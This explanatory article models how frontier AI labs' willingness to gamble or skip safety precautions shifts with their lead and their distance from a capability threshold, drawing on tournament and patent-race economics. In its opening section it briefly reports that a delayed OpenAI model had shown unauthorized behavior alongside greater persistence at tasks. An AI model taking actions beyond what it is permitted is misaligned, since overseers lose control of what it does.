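# When Racing Toward a Capability Threshold Raises or Lowers AI Labs' Appetite for Risk

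## What does it mean for a lab to take a risk in a race?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete to reach new levels of capability first. A capability threshold is a level that rivals believe brings a large prize to whoever reaches it first. The usual candidate is AI that can do most of the work of AI research. Racing toward such a prize can make a lab either bolder or more careful than it would be alone. Economists have studied both responses since the early 1980s, mostly outside AI, in settings such as promotions within firms, patents and investment funds.

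Suppose a lab expects to reach a threshold in a few months and has a new model ready that would earn money and speed up its own engineers. It can release the model now or test it for two more months. The tests may find a dangerous fault or nothing at all, and a rival may use the two months to catch up.

Two labs faced versions of this choice in the autumn of 2026. In late September OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. On November 30 Anthropic put off its next model by at least six weeks. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, its chief executive,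 Dario Amodei, called a delay of that length "very substantial". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one.

### Three things that go by the name of risk

Suppose the lab puts half of its computing power into an unproven training method. If the method works, the lab jumps ahead; if it fails, the lab has wasted money and several months. A technical gamble, or gamble for short, is a choice like this one that widens the spread of possible progress, whether or not it lowers the average. It need not endanger anybody, since a lab can gamble heavily and still run every safety test it knows.

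A shortcut means skipping a precaution to move faster, which raises the chance of an accident. Releasing the model today is a shortcut if the two months of testing had a real chance of finding a problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building human-level AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a laboratory game in which a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. The extra half step was certain, but the player accepted a growing chance of a setback at the end of the race if they won or tied. A gamble differs from a shortcut because the extra speed is itself uncertain.

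In that game, only the player who had moved unsafely suffered the setback. Such a loss is a private accident cost, and it can range from losing a few customers to being eliminated from the race.

Advancing the frontier is a different kind of risk. A lab that trains a model more capable than any in existence may expose everyone to danger even if it takes every known precaution, because nobody yet knows what such a model will do. The shared hazard is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends every competitor's payoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Gan also separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates with every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with every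 gain in capability. A pause in training removes only the second danger, because the existing model stays in use.

A lab has less reason to fear a shared hazard than the total harm would suggest, because it bears only part of that harm. If three labs have equal stakes in the future, a disaster destroys all three stakes, but the lab whose speed caused it loses only its own. Each lab in Gan's model therefore counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Economic models differ on which labs add to the hazard. In Gan's model, a disaster can start at any lab. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard depends only on how far the most capable AI model is ahead of safety, so a lab that is still catching up to the leader adds nothing to it.

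A lab can accept one of these risks and refuse another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, says the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. The essay rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei refuses shortcuts but accepts some advance of the frontier. He asks for pacing, which means advancing capability only as fast as safety work can keep up.

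Press accounts of the delay show how easily the two are confused. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a pause in the model's release, while Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a pause in its training. Holding back a finished model to improve its safeguards avoids a shortcut, but pausing training also slows the frontier. OpenAI did both within about a week in September, pausing the training of its most advanced models and then delaying GPT-6.1 Astra.

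The distinction also affects which evidence applies to AI. Most of the older research on contests concerns gambles, because an investor or a job candidate who bets and loses seldom harms a competitor. But people who worry about AI are mostly worried about shortcuts and the shared hazard. Applying a finding about gambles to these other risks requires a separate argument, and some findings do not apply at all.

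### The parts of a race

A tournament is a competition in which the reward depends on rank rather than absolute performance. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, introduced the idea to explain pay inside firms, where the winner of a promotion gets the same raise regardless of the margin. They showed that when workers are indifferent to risk, paying by rank can produce the same effort as paying by output.

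The leader is the rival ahead, the follower is the one behind, and the lead is the gap in progress between them. Distance is the progress, or the time, still needed to reach the threshold. These two measures can differ greatly for the same race. Gan measures capability on an index from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and spends about 15 of them on the first half. If a lab is at the midpoint when its rival finishes, it still has half the index to cover but is only about three months behind at full speed.

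An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no rival can gain by changing only its own. It can still leave every rival worse off than another outcome would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two equal labs each decide whether to test. If both test, each can expect 50. If only one skips the tests, it can expect 65, even allowing for accidents, and the other can expect 30. If both skip, neither gains an advantage, and accidents reduce what each can expect to 40. Each lab does better by skipping whatever the other does (65 against 50, or 40 against 30), so both skip and expect 40, although both could expect 50 if they tested. A race can also have several equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh find conditions in which all-out racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs then depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

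How much risk a racing lab takes depends mostly on the size of its lead, its distance from the threshold, and how much an accident would hurt it before it gets there. A lab with a four-month lead can do the two months of testing and probably still arrive first, but a lab with a three-week lead cannot. The testing would take up most of the remaining time if the threshold is three months away, but only a small part of it if the threshold is three years away. An early release is also much less attractive if a serious accident would lose the lab its largest customers or its permission to operate.

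### Taste and incentive

Appetite for risk, in the sense of a taste for it, is only one source of risky behavior, and in a race it can be a minor one. Managers who hurry a release may like risk, as observers tend to conclude, but they may also have other reasons.

Suppose a rival's next model will score 12 on some agreed measure of progress. A lab can use a proven method that is certain to score 10, or an unproven one that has a one-third chance of scoring 16 and a two-thirds chance of scoring 4, for an average of 8. If the lab earns money in proportion to its score, the proven method is safer and earns more on average, so only a risk-seeking lab would choose the unproven one. If only first place earns money, even the most risk-averse lab should choose the unproven method, because it wins a third of the time and the proven method always loses.

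This is because a pure contest between two rivals has only two results. If *p* is the chance of winning and *u* is the value the lab puts on each result, the lab's expected value is *p* × *u*(win) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(lose). This rises with *p* for any lab that prefers winning to losing, so even a lab that dislikes risk will choose the method most likely to win. For the same reason, a lab that enjoys risk would choose the proven method if the rival were heading for a score of 9, because that method would then be certain to win. (The theory of leaders and followers covers how a lead changes the chance of winning in general.) A lab's attitude to risk matters once a third result is possible, such as an accident that leaves it worse off than second place, because its choice then depends partly on how much its managers fear that result.

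Theorists have found that even equally matched contestants have strong incentives to gamble. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, workers choose how hard to try. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, also let them choose how widely their results vary, and found a single equilibrium with too much risk and little effort. Taking more risk makes the outcome depend less on effort, so both contestants have less reason to work hard. According to Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), later theory has confirmed that risk-taking is pervasive in a general class of such contests.

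Experiments give this view partial support. Fernández Domingos and Han measured participants' attitudes to risk with a standard choice among lotteries, and those attitudes did not significantly predict who would develop unsafely. The opponent's last move did, and a player's position in the race did too, though less robustly. The null result counts against explaining unsafe play by personality alone, but attitudes to risk may still matter, since a few lottery choices measure them crudely. The analysis of moves and positions was also exploratory.

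Incentives do not fully explain risk-taking either. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of subjects played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Subjects took less risk when they were no longer shown what the winners had done and when there were fewer contestants. Copying lucky winners probably accounts for part of the excess risk, so widespread gambling among competitors is weak evidence that gambling is a good strategy.

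A lab's appetite for risk also depends on the lead it thinks it has. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that overconfident contestants can take less risk than rational ones, because each wrongly believes he is the favorite, and a favorite wants luck to play a small part. By the same reasoning, two labs that both believed they were ahead might both be careful for a while.

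Bengio and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that an organization is willing to accept, and note that AI companies often set it only implicitly, through their policies and practices. Some companies state it in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Once a rival has released a comparable model, a lab's own release adds less risk, so the same tolerance permits a release that it would have forbidden before.

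### Where a threshold differs from a finishing line

In a race between labs, the "capability threshold" is the level of ability that brings the prize. In AI policy, the phrase can also mean a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Amodei uses it in this second sense when he proposes to block models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A single advance may well cross both kinds of threshold.

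The threshold has no sharp boundary. Gan's two milestones lie 18 months apart even at full speed, and a lab could win the prize at any of several points between them. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already "starting to happen" across the industry, which suggests that labs reach the threshold gradually. Capabilities are also uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, so a lab may pass one reasonable test of the threshold and fail another. Unlike a fund manager who is behind in December and knows exactly when the year ends, a lab has to guess how far away the threshold is, and its rival may guess differently.

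Second place may also be worth something. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) analyzes players whose scores move at random and who each decide when to stop. They gamble longest when the winner takes everything and stop soonest when every rank earns the same. The value of second place matters even more when accidents are possible. In another invented example, a lab that is behind has a 20 percent chance of coming first if it is careful, and otherwise comes second. A shortcut raises its chance of coming first to 35 percent but brings a 30 percent chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing. In the remaining 35 percent of cases, it comes second. If first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, the shortcut is worth 35 on average and care is worth 20. If second place is worth 60, the shortcut is worth 56 and care 68. Care is the better choice once second place is worth more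 than a third of the first prize. Nobody knows how much second place in AI is worth relative to first, but a lab that expects to keep a profitable business after losing the race has good reason to protect it.

Accounts of the race also differ on whether it ends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage that rivals could never reverse. Fear of such an advantage may be enough to make otherwise responsible developers cut corners, whether or not it exists. In Gan's model, the danger ends at the upper milestone, on the assumption that a very capable AI still under control could, for example, help align its successors. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. The two firms earn profits continuously, more when their own capability rises and less when their rival's does, until a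 disaster puts an end to both. In a race of that kind, a lab that releases two months early gains a period of higher profits but risks losing all its later profits to a disaster that the skipped tests might have prevented.

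## Does a lead make a rival cautious and a deficit make it bold?

Suppose two labs will compare their progress on a fixed date, and the one that is ahead will win everything. Neither knows exactly how far it will get by then. If each lab's final progress follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and their luck is independent, the difference between the two also follows one. Its average is the gap between what the two labs can expect to achieve, *g*, and its standard deviation, *s*, combines the uncertainty of both. The leader wins if the difference turns out to be positive, so

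leader's chance of winning = Φ(*g*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The follower's chance is the rest, Φ(−*g*/*s*).

### What luck is worth to a follower

With a gap of one unit and a combined standard deviation of 1, the leader wins 84 percent of the time and the follower 16 percent. If the follower takes a gamble that doubles the combined standard deviation to 2 without improving its average performance, its chance of winning rises to 31 percent and the leader's falls to 69 percent.

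The follower would even accept a gamble that slowed its average progress. If the gamble reduced that progress by one unit, the gap would grow to 2, the ratio of gap to spread would return to 1, and the follower's chance would return to 16 percent. The follower therefore benefits if the reduction is less than one unit. For any gap, doubling the spread offsets a loss of average progress as large as the gap itself, so a follower that is further behind will accept worse gambles.

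| Gap | Follower's chance, spread of 1 | Follower's chance, spread of 2 | Most average progress worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 3 |

A leader will also give up some average progress for more certainty. With a gap of 1 and a combined spread of 2, it would give up as much as half a unit to bring the spread back to 1. But it can reduce only its own share of the uncertainty, so caution alone cannot undo a follower's gamble. Suppose each lab starts with a standard deviation of 0.71, for a combined spread of 1, and the follower raises its own to 1.87, which brings the combined spread to 2. If the leader then removed all the uncertainty from its own work, its chance of winning would rise only from 69 to 70 percent.

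Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, gave the same advice for more complicated contests, including some with several rounds. A contestant that is weak, whether because of low ability, a handicap or poor earlier rounds, should make its results as variable as possible, and a strong one should make them as steady as possible. In some contests, a contestant in between does best with moderate risk.

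All this assumes that second place is worth nothing and that a failed gamble sets a lab back but cannot force it out of the race. It also applies only to gambles. A shortcut that adds a small, certain amount of progress changes the gap but not the spread. If the gap and the spread are both 1, an extra 0.1 units of progress raises the follower's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points and the leader's by 2.3. Under the formula, a leader therefore has good reason to refuse gambles but almost no reason to refuse shortcuts.

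### More than two rivals

When two rivals are level, neither can improve its chance of winning by widening the spread of its possible results, because that chance stays at one half. But with three evenly matched labs, each starts with a one-third chance. If one of them takes a very wide gamble, its result will almost certainly be far above or far below both of the others, so its chance of winning rises toward one half.

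A less extreme gamble still gives a lab most of the gain. If one lab triples the standard deviation of its progress and the others do not respond, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 43 percent, and the others fall to 29 percent each. If a second lab then does the same, its chance rises from 29 to 37 percent, and the last careful lab's falls to 27. Once that lab gambles too, all three are back at 33 percent. Each lab does better by gambling whatever the others do, but together they gain nothing. If the gamble also lowers average progress, all three are slower than if none had gambled.

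*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* shows that each contestant's best choice, whatever the others do, is riskier performance if fewer than half of them win and safer performance if more than half do. In a race among three or more labs for a single prize, fewer than half win, so each lab's best choice is the riskier one.

A wide enough gamble pulls any contestant's chance of winning towards one half, so it helps anyone whose chance is below that. In a crowded race, this can include the leader. A lab with a 35 percent chance of winning, against four rivals with about 16 percent each, is clearly ahead but can still gain from a gamble. A leader has good reason for caution only if it is more likely to win than all its rivals combined.

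### When rivals also choose how hard to work

The calculations so far hold effort fixed. The equally matched contestants in Hvide's tournament also choose their effort, and they gamble heavily so that both can work less. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* describes the contest in two stages, with the players first choosing how risky to be and then how hard to work.

Suppose the prize is worth 2.5 and *e* units of effort cost *e*²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. For two level rivals, a little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of about 0.4/*s*, the height of the bell curve at its center. Each therefore adds effort until its marginal cost, *e*, equals its marginal benefit, 2.5 × 0.4/*s*, or 1/*s*. With a spread of 1, each puts in one unit of effort at a cost of 0.5. With a spread of 2, each puts in half a unit at a cost of 0.125. Both still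 win half the time, so without any agreement to ease off, each can expect 1.125 after costs in the riskier contest, where the spread is 2, compared with 0.75 in the safer one.

When effort is expensive, a small lead does not end the truce. If one of these rivals is a tenth of a unit ahead, doubling the spread lowers its chance of winning by about two percentage points but raises its expected payoff after costs from 0.86 to 1.18. With a lead of a full unit, the lower chance of winning outweighs the saving in costs. Doubling the spread then cuts the leader's expected payoff from 1.92 to 1.63, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

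Hvide also found that low risk and high effort can be an equilibrium if the top prize goes to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. An employer can redesign a bonus this way, but nobody sets the prize for reaching a capability threshold.

Contestants can gamble heavily and still work hard. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) gives the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a railway company's contest to find the best locomotive. The entrants chose how much to gamble through their designs. *Cycloped*, powered by a horse, was relatively predictable; *Novelty* might have achieved unprecedented power or failed spectacularly; and *Rocket* won. In the paper's model, contestants choose effort and risk at the same time and can take any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged and never makes output negative. For a wide range of effort costs, giving all the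 prize money to the winner produces more effort than any other way of dividing it, and it also tends to make results more variable.

The order of decisions probably explains part of the difference. Hvide's contestants gain from a gamble because their rival responds by easing off, and a rival who chooses effort at the same time cannot respond. Kim and colleagues also allow many more kinds of gamble than Hvide did. Labs can often see roughly what their rivals are betting on, but they keep many details secret, so neither model fits them exactly.

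### When the lead keeps changing

A lab can change how much risk it takes during a race, for example by stopping once a gamble has paid off. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) models a contest that allows such changes. The lead drifts at a constant rate that neither player controls, with random fluctuations whose size the players can influence at every moment. One player tries to make the lead positive at a fixed deadline, and the other tries to make it negative.

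The simplest version has no drift, and both players choose between the same two levels of risk. The follower gambles and the leader plays safe until the deadline, whatever the size of the lead. When they change places, they also swap strategies, so the total variance is always the sum of the two levels, and the leader's chance of winning is still Φ(*g*/*s*).

Being able to switch risk levels helps a player only if its rival cannot do the same. Suppose one player can set the total spread at 2 whenever it is behind and 1 whenever it is ahead, and the other cannot respond. If they start level, the first player wins two-thirds of the time.

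If there is a drift in the gap between the labs, "ahead" in this version means expected to be ahead at the deadline. A lab that is two units behind today but gaining one unit a month, with three months to go, can expect to finish one unit ahead, so it should play safe and its rival should gamble. Labs that compare only their current models may therefore misjudge which of them has reason to gamble.

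McNamara's fixed deadline suits fund managers better than labs. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, removed the deadline. Two firms race over an unlimited number of periods, and in each period each firm chooses between a steady method and a more variable one. Cabral gave conditions under which the leader chooses the steady method and the follower chooses the variable one.

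Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a continuous version in which players affect only the variance of the lead, not its average movement. Players earn income continuously, and it rises with their lead but has upper and lower limits. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind.

The limits on income explain much of this. Suppose two firms always share 100 a month. A firm that leads by three or more steps takes all of it, and a firm that leads by two takes 80. When the lead is three steps, a gamble that is equally likely to widen or narrow it by one step would give the leader either 100 or 80, and it already gets 100. The follower gets nothing now and would get either nothing or 20.

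Patience matters because smaller leads can produce the opposite incentives. Suppose a one-step lead in the same market earns 55, and firms that are level earn 50 each. A firm that leads by one step and cares only about next month should gamble, since it will then earn 50 or 80, an average of 65. Its rival, which earns 45 now, would get 50 or 20 by gambling and should avoid it. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why enough patience restores the usual pattern of a cautious leader and a bold follower. A very patient firm knows that the lead will change hands many times, so its long-run prospects are close to an even share wherever it stands now. Any leader that earns more than half is then doing better than it can expect to do later, and it loses more by being caught than it gains by moving further ahead.

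Both firms may also gamble at once. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, the working-paper version of the 2007 article, give a condition under which both choose risk when neither is far ahead, so that a dominant firm emerges quickly. Both can gain from this if their combined earnings are larger when they are further apart, but not if the total is fixed, because one firm's gain is then the other's loss. Suppose two level firms in a price war earn 20 each, while a clear leader would earn 100 and its follower 10. Each would then prefer an even chance of 100 or 10, worth 55 on average, to staying level. A race can therefore be most dangerous when the firms are nearly level, even if each would become careful once it had a comfortable lead.

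Caution can also disappear when the lead is large. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models two contestants who pay a running cost for as long as they compete, and whichever is ahead may win at any moment. Each can advance steadily, make a risky move, or quit for good. The follower always makes the risky move until it quits, even if that move is slower on average than the steady one. When the risky move is slower on average, the follower quits at a wider gap if the prize is larger relative to the running cost, so a very large prize can keep it gambling from far behind.

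The leader in Liu's model behaves differently depending on how good the risky move is:

- If it is no faster on average than steady progress, the leader never makes it.
- If it is much faster, both contestants make it all the time.
- If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe while its lead is small and gambles once the follower is close to quitting, in order to drive the follower out.

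In the last case, the leader takes more risk as its lead grows. A gamble might end the contest immediately by making the rival quit, and if it fails, the rival is still unlikely to catch up. Players in Anderson and Cabral's model cannot quit, so they never have this motive.

### Choosing a different path

A follower can also make the race less predictable without choosing a more uncertain project. If both labs bet on the same method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the gap between them will hardly move. The formula captures this through the combined standard deviation. If the labs' own standard deviations are *a* and *b*, and ρ is the correlation between their results, then

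*s*² = *a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*.

Suppose each lab has a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the combined spread is 0.45, and the follower wins about 1 percent of the time. If the follower switches to an unrelated method that is just as good and just as uncertain, the correlation falls to zero, the combined spread rises to 1.41, and its chance of winning rises to 24 percent.

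In Cabral's 2000 paper, this choice is the only one firms make. Each of two firms has a fixed research budget and picks one of two paths every period. Firms on the same path either both advance one step or both fail to, while firms on different paths succeed or fail independently. His example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. Each chooses which ceramic to test, and a given ceramic works or fails regardless of who tests it.

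If the two paths are equally promising, the follower tries to take a different path from the leader, and the leader tries to take the same one. Each would do worse if its choice were predictable, so each picks at random with equal odds. If one path is slightly better, the leader picks it more than half the time and the follower less than half. The follower gives up some expected progress for a better chance of a result that the leader does not share.

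Suppose the better path succeeds half the time and the other 40 percent of the time. If the leader takes the better path and the follower takes the other, the follower gains a step with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, and loses one with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. If the follower took the leader's path, the gap could not change. A follower far enough behind prefers the 20 percent chance of closing the gap, which can be rational even though the gap will grow on average and the gamble will usually end badly. Cabral calls this tendency of leaders to pull further ahead "increasing dominance."

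The result has limits, most of which Cabral points out. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. If the lead is small and the firms are impatient, the gap may shrink on average. The result also assumes that the firms choose at the same time. Cabral conjectures that a leader who could see the follower's choice first would pull away more, and that a follower who could see the leader's choice first would close some of the gap.

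He considers the restriction to two players especially important, and compares the race to competitive sailing. With only two boats, the leader can "cover" the other by copying its moves, so any change in the wind affects both. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated. Similarly, a leading lab with several rivals cannot copy all of them unless it has the resources to pursue several methods at once.

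A follower may also abandon the standard method because it has become too expensive. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016), two firms compete to offer the better product, and a single success takes the follower past the leader. The standard method costs the follower more the further behind it is, because it has to acquire the knowledge and skills the leader has built up. A "crazy" method is less likely to succeed for the same effort, but its cost does not depend on the gap. Once the gap is wide enough, the follower switches to the crazy method and keeps using it until it succeeds. The firms in this model are indifferent to risk, so the switch comes entirely from the difference in costs.

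Andrews's main example is also from superconductors. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected organic compounds to give the next improvement. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich considered a backwater in the field, were not experts in organic compounds, and catching up with the experts had become steadily harder. They instead tried a class of metal oxides called perovskites, and their compound superconducted at 30 degrees above absolute zero, far above the previous record. We can't tell from one success how often such bets succeed, because researchers whose unusual materials failed are not remembered.

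The long shot also gives the leader less reason to build a large lead. When only the standard method is available, a follower becomes discouraged as the gap widens and eventually stops trying, which rewards the leader for pulling away. A follower that has switched to a long shot does not become any more discouraged as the gap grows. In Andrews's simulations, making the long shot slightly cheaper reduced both firms' effort while they were still close. The prediction that followers switch depends on the rising cost of catching up. A follower that can learn the leader's methods cheaply, for instance from published papers or from people it hires, has much less reason to leave the standard method.

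## Does getting closer to the threshold make rivals bolder?

A one-month lead matters much more when the threshold is six weeks away than when it is five years away. Suppose one lab is one unit of progress ahead, and the difference between the two labs' luck each month has a standard deviation of 1. If each month's luck is independent, the standard deviation after *t* months is √*t*, so the leader's chance of winning with *t* months left is Φ(1/√*t*). That chance is 60 percent with 16 months left, 69 percent with four and 84 percent with one.

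A gamble also helps the follower more when less time is left. Suppose the follower can double the spread for a single month. With 16 months to go, this raises its chance of winning by less than one percentage point, because luck in the other 15 months matters much more. With four months to go, it adds about four points, and in the last month it adds 15. A follower with plenty of time can also wait to see whether ordinary luck closes the gap, but near the end it has little time for that to happen.

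This example has a fixed deadline, whereas a race to a threshold ends when a competitor reaches a set level of progress. In a pure race, progress beyond that level is worth nothing, so a big jump can be worth no more than a small one.

### A race of a few steps

In a simple model of the race, two labs are a few steps from the threshold. Each round, each lab either plays safe and moves one step, or gambles and has an even chance of moving two steps or none. Both options average one step. The first lab to reach the threshold wins, and labs that reach it in the same round split the prize. The labs choose at the same time and know each other's position. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last positions and working back.

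If each lab is one step from the threshold, a safe move is certain to reach it, so two labs that play safe tie and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lab that gambled alone would reach the threshold only half the time, and even then it would tie, so its chance of winning would be 25 percent. Both labs therefore play safe.

If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader plays safe and crosses the threshold. The follower is certain to lose if it also plays safe. If it gambles, it ties half the time and wins half of those ties, so its chance of winning rises from zero to 25 percent.

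If both labs have two steps left and only one gambles, it has a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold immediately, while its rival is still a step short. If the gamble fails, it still needs two steps while its rival needs one, and its chance of winning falls to 25 percent. Its overall chance of winning is half of 100 plus half of 25, or 62.5 percent, which leaves the safe lab with 37.5 percent. The safe lab would do better by gambling too, so both gamble and each again has a 50 percent chance.

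| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's best move | Follower's best move | Follower's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Safe | Safe | 50% |
| 1, 2 | Safe | Gamble | 25% |
| 1, 3 | Safe | Makes no difference | 0% |
| 2, 2 | Gamble | Gamble | 50% |
| 2, 3 | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | 25% |
| 3, 3 | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | 50% |

When both rivals are three steps from the line, a lone gambler is equally likely to end the round ahead, needing one step to its rival's two, or behind, needing three to its rival's two. Its chances of winning from those positions are 75 and 25 percent, which average to the 50 percent it had before gambling. Gambling alone also gains nothing at five steps each, but a lone gambler wins 53 percent of the time at four steps each and just under 52 percent at six. This alternation between odd and even distances comes from the fixed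 size of the jump and would disappear in a more realistic race. The trend at even distances is more informative. Level rivals become bolder as they approach the line, because the gain from gambling alone grows from about 2 points at six steps to 3 at four and 12.5 at two. At one step, gambling alone lowers the chance of winning by 25 points, because an ordinary step is already enough to cross the line.

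A lead also becomes safer as the leader nears the threshold. A leader who is one step ahead wins 66 percent of the time with five steps left, 69 percent with three and 75 percent with one. A leader who is two steps ahead wins 81 percent of the time with four steps left and is certain to win with one.

Unlike gambles, shortcuts can become more attractive as labs near the threshold. Suppose two labs are tied and one gains a free extra step by skipping a precaution. The step raises its chance of winning by 16 percentage points when both labs have six steps left, 19 at four, 25 at two and 50 at one. A lab one step from the threshold therefore has the most reason to take a shortcut, even though it has the least reason to gamble, at least if an accident cannot stop it before it crosses.

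### Leapfrogging and giving up

Most theories of multi-stage races deal with effort, meaning how much each rival spends on research, rather than risk, meaning how widely its results vary. Effort and risk can move in opposite directions. For example, a losing lab might halve its budget and put what remains into a long shot.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a small head start is enough to end a race. In their simplest model, two firms pay a running cost to do research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two firms that both continue until the discovery. The firm that started later drops out immediately, even if it started only a day later and would have had almost the same chance of winning.

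If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to make staying in the race worthwhile even against an active rival. From then on it would never quit, and the follower would lose money by staying. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to spend anything now. A discovery still depends on luck in this model, but the follower gives up because it can never become the favorite by overtaking the leader in experience, which the paper calls "leapfrogging."

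Competition returns once leapfrogging is possible. In a second model, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable one. A firm with less experience can get lucky, finish this first stage early and drive the former leader out. Because this can happen, both firms may stay in the race for a time, although they cannot both expect to profit from staying to the end.

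Secrecy can have the same effect. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm learns what its rival did only after the period is over. Each period, it can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost. If both firms cross the line in the same period, the one with more total progress wins. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and a two-step sprint costs 3. The leader needs one step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can draw level by sprinting. But if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader's extra spending would be wasted. So both firms choose at random. The leader sprints 40 percent of the time and otherwise takes one step, while the follower sprints 40 percent of the time and otherwise quits. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

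As firms learn about a rival's progress with less delay, the lead needed to end the race shrinks, until any lead is enough. A larger prize increases the lead needed and keeps tied firms sprinting over a longer stretch. A slight lead is therefore unlikely to end a race between secretive labs for a very large prize.

### Effort near the finish

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes a race without luck. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all. The main model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds technological uncertainty. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes.

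A worked example appears in Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that covers part of the same ground. Two firms must each complete three steps, and a firm's effort sets the chance per unit of time that it completes the next one. Extra effort becomes steadily more expensive. For a prize worth 1, the equilibrium efforts are:

| Own steps left | Rival has 1 left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
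|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Firms that are level more than double their effort between the first step and the last, from 0.30 to 0.67. A follower that needs three steps when its rival needs one almost gives up, with an effort of 0.07. The leader eases off too. A leader with one step left works less hard against a distant follower (0.17) than a leader with two steps left does against a close one (0.31), so the gap between rivals can affect effort more than the distance to the finish.

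Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of steps ahead, so there is no fixed finish line. A firm one step ahead works as hard as it did when the two were tied, while its rival works half as hard. When the lead is two steps, the leader's effort falls to half of what it was when they were tied, and the rival's falls to an eighth. The leader is then four times as likely as its rival to complete the next step, so leads tend to grow.

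Other models produce many of the same results. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. Followers are also discouraged in *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a version of the 1987 model with continuous time and progress.

Laboratory evidence is weaker. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, which tested the 1987 model, tied competitors invested more near the end. But investment rose with progress in general, which the theory does not explain, and leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. The race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied both the lead and the distance to the target, and found that average effort was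 highest among tied players. There is therefore more evidence that tied rivals increase their effort than that followers give up.

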